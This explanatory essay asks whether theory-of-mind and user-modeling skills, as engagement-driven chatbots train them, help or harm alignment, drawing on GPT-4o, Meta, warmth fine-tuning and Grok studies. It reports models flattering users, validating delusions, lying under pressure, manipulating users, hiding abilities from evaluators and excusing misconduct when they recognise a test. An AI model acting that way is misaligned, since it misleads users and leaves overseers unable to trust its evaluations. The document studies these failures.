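# Whether Engagement-Driven Social and User-Modeling Skills Help or Harm AI Alignment

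## The skills in question and the two claims about them

Conversational AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can often infer what a user feels, believes and wants from a few lines of text. They adjust their replies accordingly, and many now store what they have learned for the next conversation. Researchers disagree about what these skills mean for safety. Some argue that a system has to understand people before it can serve them well. Others argue that the same understanding makes a system better at manipulating people and at recognising who is testing it. The companies that build chatbots have a commercial reason to improve these skills whichever view is right.

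OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a statement of the company's aims, gives the example of a user who asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" ChatGPT is meant to help her think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give a verdict. If she has not slept after a quarrel, doing this well requires the system to detect her distress, infer whether she wants a decision or a listener, and judge whether the quarrel was a bad evening or a sign of danger. The same skills can also be used to keep her talking. A system that infers that she is lonely and would like to hear that the boyfriend is to blame can agree with her, sympathise at length and end with a question that keeps her typing, and she may well rate that reply higher.

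### The skills and the terms for them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on chimpanzees. A chatbot uses this ability when it infers that a user thinks her boyfriend read her message and ignored it, and predicts that she will answer his next one angrily.

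Emotional intelligence means recognising emotions and responding to them fittingly. An AI system can show it through behaviour alone, for example by answering a bereaved user gently and briefly, whether or not it feels anything. Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, ties theory of mind to cognitive empathy, which is the kind that matters for chatbots. The distinction is important because someone can know what hurts a person without wanting to spare them. Street cites studies of school bullying in which the ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims.

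A system's user model is whatever it represents about the person it is talking to. Part of it may be in the system's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes how Chen and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) to detect characteristics of a text's author. The probes were almost perfectly accurate at first and averaged 80% on real human conversations, with accuracy rising as a conversation went on. The user model also includes the text of the conversation so far and stored memory. According to a guide to ChatGPT's 2026 memory system by Digital Applied (2026), a background process now assembles the memory from many past chats without the user asking. An entry saying that the user is going to Singapore in July is updated after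 the trip to say that the user went.

An engagement signal is a measure of user response, such as ratings, time spent or return visits, that a developer uses to train or select models. A well-documented case is OpenAI's choice of an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on groups of users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated the user. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday and had decided to withdraw it by that Sunday, after users complained of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery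 at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

A system is aligned if it tries to do what people want or value, which is different from being able to do it. A chatbot that could set out the boyfriend's side of the quarrel fairly, but leaves it out because agreement earns better ratings, is capable but not aligned. What a person wants can also be unclear. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to pick the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge their existing political biases. Giving the voter those answers would defeat their goal of choosing the best candidate.

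Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them sound reasons. The chatbot gives the user a reason to consider when it points out that she has described the same quarrel four times this year, but it exploits her loneliness when it tells her that nobody else understands her the way it does.

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being trained, tested or used. User awareness is the part that concerns who the system is talking to, such as whether a user is a worried teenager or a safety tester playing one. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the general release of OpenAI's GPT-6, relays OpenAI's observation that its models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. In many cases, the models excused their misconduct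 by saying that the scenario was artificial.

Finally, differential development means influencing the order in which technologies or capabilities arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. For example, a developer might finish a reliable test for manipulation before releasing a more persuasive model.

### Why developers want these skills

People increasingly ask chatbots for help that depends on understanding the person asking. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives statistics on how adults use the consumer versions of ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), an automated classifier sorted a million messages a month, and the share unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The data exclude business accounts, so they understate work use. Practical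 guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (Axios, 2025) cites a Washington Post analysis in which about a tenth of chats seemed to be about emotions. Users also notice when the tone changes. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, presented the GPT-5.1 models of November 2025 as better at "bringing IQ and EQ together", after complaints that GPT-5 was cold. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, even though Fortune (2026) estimated that only about 100,000 people still used it every day.

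The revenue comes from subscriptions and, increasingly, advertising. OpenAI shows advertisements only on its free tier and its cheap Go plan, and about three-quarters of free users' requests are unrelated to work, as Rijo notes. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising at an annualised $1 billion in August 2026, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put it at $3 billion by early December, though holiday shopping had inflated the figure somewhat from $2 billion before the season. Long conversations are not profitable in themselves. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) links the bankruptcy filing of Character.ai, a platform for chatting with fictional characters, to computing costs that rise with every conversation.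 A developer needs users who come back and who pay or see advertisements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### The two claims

Street states the hopeful claim cautiously. Accurate theory of mind "might" help a system work out what a user is really asking for, explain things at the right level, predict how a decision would affect people, and arbitrate between people whose interests conflict. It might also improve a system's moral judgement, because people judge an act partly by the beliefs and intentions behind it. A chatbot that grasps this can suggest that a user not hold a grudge against a friend who left them off a guest list by accident. It can also decline to help when it infers that a user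 means harm. Street cites developmental studies in which children became more cooperative as their theory of mind matured, which gives the claim some support. But children acquire theory of mind alongside affection, discipline and a stake in being liked, so these studies are only weak evidence about language models.

Companies make a stronger version of the claim. "Our goals are aligned with yours," OpenAI told its users in 2025, reasoning that people who get real help will want more of it and keep subscribing. The company therefore rejected time spent as its measure of success, but it still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. This argument assumes that people go back to what is good for them. HH is a counterexample from the company's own records, since users did go back to it. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also casts doubt on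 the assumption. It combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long trial of 981 people, and those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the ones who used ChatGPT most. The correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more, but in either case heavy use is poor evidence that a user is doing well.

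The pessimistic claim is that better theory of mind makes existing harms worse and new ones possible. Nguyen notes that people use theory of mind to deceive and exploit one another, and surveys how language models could do the same. Systems could extract beliefs and preferences from innocuous conversation, which would help fraudsters personalise their approaches. They could deceive users more precisely, mislead the people who evaluate them, and win unearned trust or attachment. Several systems working together could collude while under supervision. Some of the concern came early and from inside the industry. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

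Nguyen gives stronger evidence for the harms than for their cause. The experiments in the survey show models deceiving users under pressure and hiding their abilities from evaluators, but they were not designed to test whether a model with better theory of mind would have done more of it. Street reports an experiment that comes closer to testing this. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents negotiate and varied how many mental states each agent could chain together ("I think you believe that she knows" contains three). Agents that could handle longer chains scored higher, up to a length of five. The advantage came from the depth of mind-reading itself, but every agent was pursuing its own score, so the experiment does not show how the same depth would affect an agent with a different goal.

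The two claims are compatible, and Street holds both. The more accurately a system reads people, the better it can understand what they want and help them, but also the better it can manipulate or out-negotiate them. Despite the risks in the survey, Nguyen looks for ways to keep the useful part of this ability, for example by making a model unlearn particular capabilities or by altering its activations. So the dispute is over which effect dominates in practice, and whether developers can get the help without the power to manipulate.

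### Inference, manner and objective

Much of the argument is easier to follow if one separates what a system can infer about people, how it responds, and the objective its inferences serve. With the sleepless user, the system infers that she is upset, lonely and half decided. How it responds includes the reply's warmth, its length and how it ends. The objective could be to serve her own considered interests, to bring her back tomorrow, or to make a sale. The two replies imagined earlier rest on the same inference and can be equally warm, but they differ in their objective.

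Street makes a related distinction between adapting the tone of an answer to a user's state of mind and adapting its content. The engagement objective has most of its effect on content, which is also what a user is least able to check. A good teacher leaves out what the pupil already knows, but a chatbot can use the same skill to keep a user talking, by leaving out the one fact that would have persuaded her to go to bed, and she cannot see what is missing.

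Recent products show that the three do not always change together. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists, working with the charity Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and more specific in its advice, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long exchange. Its inference improved while its manner became colder. When users complained of the coldness, OpenAI let them choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", which are settings for manner. One release changes many things at once, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it does show that a system can detect distress better without flattering more.

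A model's style can also reveal its objective. TechRadar quotes an OpenAI update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one of its models. Such phrases add nothing to an answer but give the reader a reason to continue the conversation.

Advertising relies on the same inference about what a user wants but uses it for a different objective. Engage's *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026), from the Italian trade press, reports that since 29 October OpenAI has by default allowed its software to rewrite an advertisement's headline, text, images and link in real time to fit the user's conversation. The company is also testing what OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents, chatbots that talk to a user on behalf of a business after the user clicks on its advertisement. Although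 it works for the seller, such an agent needs to understand what the customer wants just as well as ChatGPT does.

The objective is the hardest of the three to observe. Anyone can see a system's manner, and a researcher can test its inferences by asking questions with known answers. Researchers can see its objective only in what it does across many situations, including ones where it has no reason to think anyone is checking. Engagement signals also do not distinguish the three. The sleepless user might give a thumbs-up because the reply was insightful, because it was kind or because it took her side, and training on that thumbs-up strengthens whatever prompted it.

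## What training for warmth and user approval teaches a model

User reactions influence a model's behaviour through a short training cycle that developers repeat many times. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the software scores them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

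Most users never rate anything, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with equal scores giving even odds. When the score stands for approval, training pushes up expected approval:

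J(π) = E[r(x, y)]

J is the average score over the prompts that users send and the responses that the model, π, gives. It does not show why a response scored well, so if the share of users who give a thumbs-up rises from 60% to 70%, J rises by the same amount whether the cause is better help, a more pleasing manner or flattery. Flattery is often the easiest of these to learn, because it requires no knowledge beyond what the user has just typed.

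### When approval rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers normally add a penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from the original, π₀, so the full objective is:

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

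KL measures how far the new distribution of responses is from the old one, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The best possible solution reweights the original model's responses:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Suppose a model initially agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that agreement scores 1 and correction 0.5. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 29% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65% of the time. If raters only slightly preferred agreement to correction, a developer who optimised hard enough would still get a model that mostly agrees.

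In general, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(β · r) across the original model's responses. Under weak training, sycophancy rises if responses that endorse a false belief score higher on average than responses that correct it. Under stronger training, a few flattering responses with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if corrections do better on average. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the original model agrees. If the model always corrects a given error, training has no agreeing responses to reinforce. This protects well-known facts better than judgments about who is to blame for a quarrel, where a model's responses are rarely so consistent. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

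### Training on live reactions

Meta ran this experiment on its own users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which would. They preferred hearts to the thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the thumbs-up.

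They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both versions trained with hearts. The heart predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, since few users respond warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues conclude that the lower weight is a reasonable balance, and that a developer who used the heart predictor alone would be selecting mainly for positive tone.

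Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends well. Under heavy optimisation, the model exploited this by closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A reply that subtly distorts the truth to please a user could also earn a heart, and developers would find it much harder to notice than a pointless farewell, which is easy to spot in the logs.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which staff called HH. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI also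 saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and none of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users who had tried it. After the release, the company first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good.

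OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes one ingredient at a time, so it is uncertain how much user ratings were to blame. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include any thumbs-up data because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI drew a narrower lesson in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback and promising to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But HH had also brought users back more often, and Meta's hearts correlated with retention, so a longer time horizon would not necessarily have exposed the problem. The developer still needs a measure that can give a reply a low score even when the user approves of it.

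### Training on simulated emotions

Researchers can also replace live users with simulated ones. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) had a language model play a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, the simulated person works out how it made them feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. The training prompt tells the chatbot to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

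Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its programming score rose from 26.7 to 28.0. The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated person as the training, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to the simulator. On casual conversation, which was further from the training material, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

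This method gives the chatbot a reason to work out what the person has left unsaid, which adding a friendlier tone does not. The best version wrote out its reasoning about the user before each reply, and a separate language model judged it especially good at identifying unmet needs. Praise and deep empathy became much more common in its replies. Advice stayed rare, but the little it gave came to improve the simulated person's mood instead of worsening it. This style may suit someone who wants a listener, but the sleepless user could have a pleasant evening and get no help with her decision.

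Mathematics and programming tests would not show whether such a model had become more willing to tell people what they want to hear. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, training the same base model with a reward for empathy plus terms for length and quality. Empathy improved, but the model recalled fewer facts, contradicted its own beliefs more often under pressure and became slightly more sycophantic. The result is preliminary because they did only one training run. In simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, training on user feedback even taught models to manipulate users.

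### Changing the manner alone

All of these methods change both what a model says and how it says it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only how it says it. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response with more empathy, informality and validating language while keeping its meaning and factual content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

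The researchers then tested each original model and its warm version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about 60% relative to the original rates. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary under the same title (2026), a warm model was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which is a myth. It answered that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

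The gap in error rates between the warm and original models varied with what users revealed about themselves. It grew to 11.9 points when users said they felt sad and shrank to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion.

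Several checks suggest that the training had not simply damaged the models. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing a model to be warm, without the training, also reduced its accuracy, but the loss was smaller and less consistent.

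This is good evidence that manner and content are hard to separate in practice. The rewriting was meant to leave the facts unchanged, but the models still learned to give different facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing warmth often comes with a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns one also learns the other. Another possibility is that human raters had already taught the models to favour harmony over correctness, and the fine-tuning amplified that tendency.

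The study did not test whether the warm models had become better or worse at recognising emotions or beliefs, and the training did not reward any inference about the user. Sad users in the tests said that they were sad, so detecting it took no skill. The training changed how that sadness affected the models' answers. A model with excellent theory of mind and a cold manner might show this effect more subtly or not at all, and the experiment cannot determine which.

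### Can a model be warm and accurate?

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the cause. They used a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, training models on the original responses with no change of tone. On three small models, this neutral training did about as much damage as the warm training, or more. It lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 14 points on school mathematics and 9 points on questions about misconceptions, and a small DeepSeek model's mathematics accuracy by 27 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between casual chat logs and the factual questions in the tests.

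The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The one small model in the Nature study was also the only one to lose broad knowledge, and it had no cold control. For the larger models, the cold training is evidence against a general mismatch, because it used the same conversations and mostly did no harm. That evidence is not conclusive, because training a model to be blunt might add some accuracy and hide a loss. The obvious next test is the neutral control on a large model, which neither team ran. The question formats also differed. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, which leave a warm model more room to soften a correction.

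Shi and colleagues also tried to avoid this drawback. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, in two versions. Every response in the first version was warm, while the tone in the second depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might expect agreement, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support.

The uniformly warm version received the highest empathy ratings in 17 of 18 comparisons, and its scores for factual recall, misconceptions and medical knowledge stayed within three points of the originals on all three models. But all three models became less honest under pressure, more often contradicting what they had said they believed. The small Llama's honesty score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. A model that kept its knowledge could therefore still misstate it when someone wanted a different answer.

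Adapting the tone to the subject did better on honesty, which rose by 20 points on the Qwen model and fell by only 6 and 8 points on the others. The empathy gains were small and inconsistent. Sycophancy fell but stayed very high. On a test that makes the model agree or disagree with a user's stated views, Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. Instructions alone gave similar results. GPT-4o-mini got its best score on general knowledge with a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages, while a prompt for constant warmth cut its score from 73% to 62%. None of the prompts brought its sycophancy below 89%.

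These results support limited optimism. Developers can avoid much of the loss in factual accuracy that comes with warmth by choosing suitable training data and by not making the model warm about everything. The model's tendency to agree with users is a separate problem, and developers have to train against it directly.

### Emotional intelligence and sycophancy in one product

Elon Musk's company xAI first optimised its Grok models for personality and later penalised sycophancy. Its November 2025 release announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes the model as more perceptive and more compelling to talk to. xAI trained the model's style and personality with reinforcement learning, using other AI models as judges. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*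 reports that it also took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence. When a user said they missed their cat, the old model offered general sympathy, while the new one mentioned the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day, shows that the rate at which the model adopted a user's wrong answer had risen from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 in the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 in the version that does not. This happened although xAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic. The announcement also reports fewer factual errors on ordinary requests for information, so the model appears to have become more accurate when nobody was leaning on it and more compliant when somebody was.

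In the next stage xAI strengthened the countermeasure. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a language model judged how severe any undesirable behaviour was during training and reduced the reward accordingly. The results, with lower numbers better, were as follows:

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a user's wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.19 (reasoning), 0.23 (direct) | 0.04 |
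| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lies under pressure | 0.43 | 0.49 (reasoning), 0.46 (direct) | 0.27 |
| Responds differently to users with opposite opinions | 0.36 | not reported | 0.35 |

Because a release changes many things at once, we can't be sure that the emotional training caused the rise in sycophancy in Grok 4.1, or that the penalty alone reversed it, but the pattern matches the mathematics. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. To apply it, a developer must be able to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is feasible for a chemistry question with a known answer but much harder for a user's account of a quarrel.

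The last row of the table fits this limitation. In that test, xAI takes a real question, such as what to make of UFO sightings, and adds either the opinion that aliens exist or the opinion that they don't. More than a third of the paired responses differed substantially, about as many as before the penalty. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a good answer to a believer can address different points from a good answer to a sceptic. But if training had removed flattery only from questions with a checkable answer, it would still appear in this test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04% for a later model, on an internal test in which users confidently state a wrong answer. It gives no figure for matters of opinion.

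## How well models read people, and whether the skill is separate from general ability

Training for warmth changes how a model treats a user who is sad or mistaken, but reveals little about how well the model can tell what that user feels or believes. AI researchers measure this skill with tests psychologists developed for children, and also look for representations of the user inside the network. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone could speed up or slow down progress in social skill without doing the same to general ability.

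### Testing theory of mind

The standard test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves the book to a basket while he is away. The child or model then completes the sentence "John looks for the book in the…". The right answer is "box", because John did not see the book being moved. To reason this out, the child or model has to track where the book is separately from where John thinks it is. In a control version, John stays and watches, so the right answer is "basket".

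Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 passages of this kind to 41 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could compute

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

and count a positive value as the answer "box". A model that gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2 has log odds of about 1.1. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, but the average was 56.4%, only a little better than guessing. Human participants were right 82.7% of the time. The sample included none of the leading commercial models.

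A right answer can also come from a shortcut. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) lists three: favouring whatever the story mentioned last, copying, and recognising a stock plot. Trott and colleagues guard against the first by mentioning each place twice and varying the order. Recognition of stock plots is harder to rule out, because models have been trained on so many versions of these stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classic story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Tomer Ullman changed the story by making the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but missed that the change had removed the false belief.

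The wording of a question can also help. In Trott and colleagues' data, both people and models favoured the book's old location more after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…". One explanation is that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. A model could learn that association without representing what John saw.

Early models did well on some tests of reading people, but results were worse when researchers varied the tests. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Other studies in Nguyen's survey found that GPT-4 matched adults on some standard tasks, such as detecting irony, but most models of the time did much worse than people on harder benchmarks. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that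 GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred for them.

### Results for newer models

Some researchers now use games in which a player has to act on a guess about someone else's mind. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) assigned a profession to each of two instances of a model and showed both the same four words. A chef and a surgeon, for example, might see "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "house". The players win if they pick the same word without communicating. If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "knife", which suits both professions. If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession,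 both should pick "house".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices in almost every game of the first two kinds. It did poorly in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what information the other player had. Most of the 14 models succeeded in only 20–30% of games of the second kind, usually because the informed player did not account for its partner's lack of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

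Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared models with people in two repeated games. In the first, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and an algorithm plays an employer who can inspect or not. The algorithm adapts to the player, so a good player has to anticipate how their choices will affect it. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, and GPT-5 did better than people.

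GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less than people in the employee game, but improved when prompted to predict the employer's move first. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, level with the human players. Gemini's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better prediction cannot be the whole reason for the improvement. Groups that changed their choices more often also earned more, so part of the improvement may have come from being harder to predict.

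OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so these results probably understate what the best systems can do. The games are easier than conversation in one respect, because each player learns from the rules what the other knows or wants, while a chatbot has to infer most of this from hints.

### Finding a user model inside the network

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for the results of such inferences in Llama-2-Chat, a model with 13 billion parameters. They had two language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then fed each conversation to Llama-2-Chat, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on), and recorded the activations at the last word. These form a list of 5,120 numbers, x. A linear probe learns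 a weight for each number and computes

p = σ(x · θ)

where θ is the list of weights and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, for instance that the user is an adolescent. On conversations that the probes had not seen, their accuracy ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age.

Chen and colleagues also used probes to change the model's behaviour. They trained a second set on activations at the end of the user's message. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations, which pushed it towards treating the user as a member of the chosen group. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. When GPT-4 was shown pairs of replies steered in opposite directions,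 it matched them to the intended groups at least 93% of the time.

The accuracy of about 80% on real conversations was measured on 19 users after six turns. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

High probe accuracy on the invented conversations is weak evidence of a user model, because the users' wording usually reveals their attributes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and word fragments. It was right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes. For gender, the classifier scored 0.92 and the probe 0.94, so the probe added only 0.02 of a possible 0.08. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The steering results are better evidence because they show that changing these activations changes the answers, although a model may not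 rely on the same activations without steering.

Real conversations are a harder test because people seldom state such facts about themselves. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user. On a measure that weights rare and common categories equally, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

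Their own method gives the model a natural conversation and then asks it multiple-choice questions about the user. It compresses the model's activations into a vector of 128 numbers and adds that vector to the activations of a second copy that was not given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Probes on this vector scored 0.66–0.68 on natural conversations. Probes on the uncompressed activations did slightly better, so the improvement over 0.4 probably came from using natural conversations rather than from the compression.

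The compressed vector was more useful for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction. It also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so it was not very precise. Changing the intent a model attributed to the user could also change whether it refused the same request.

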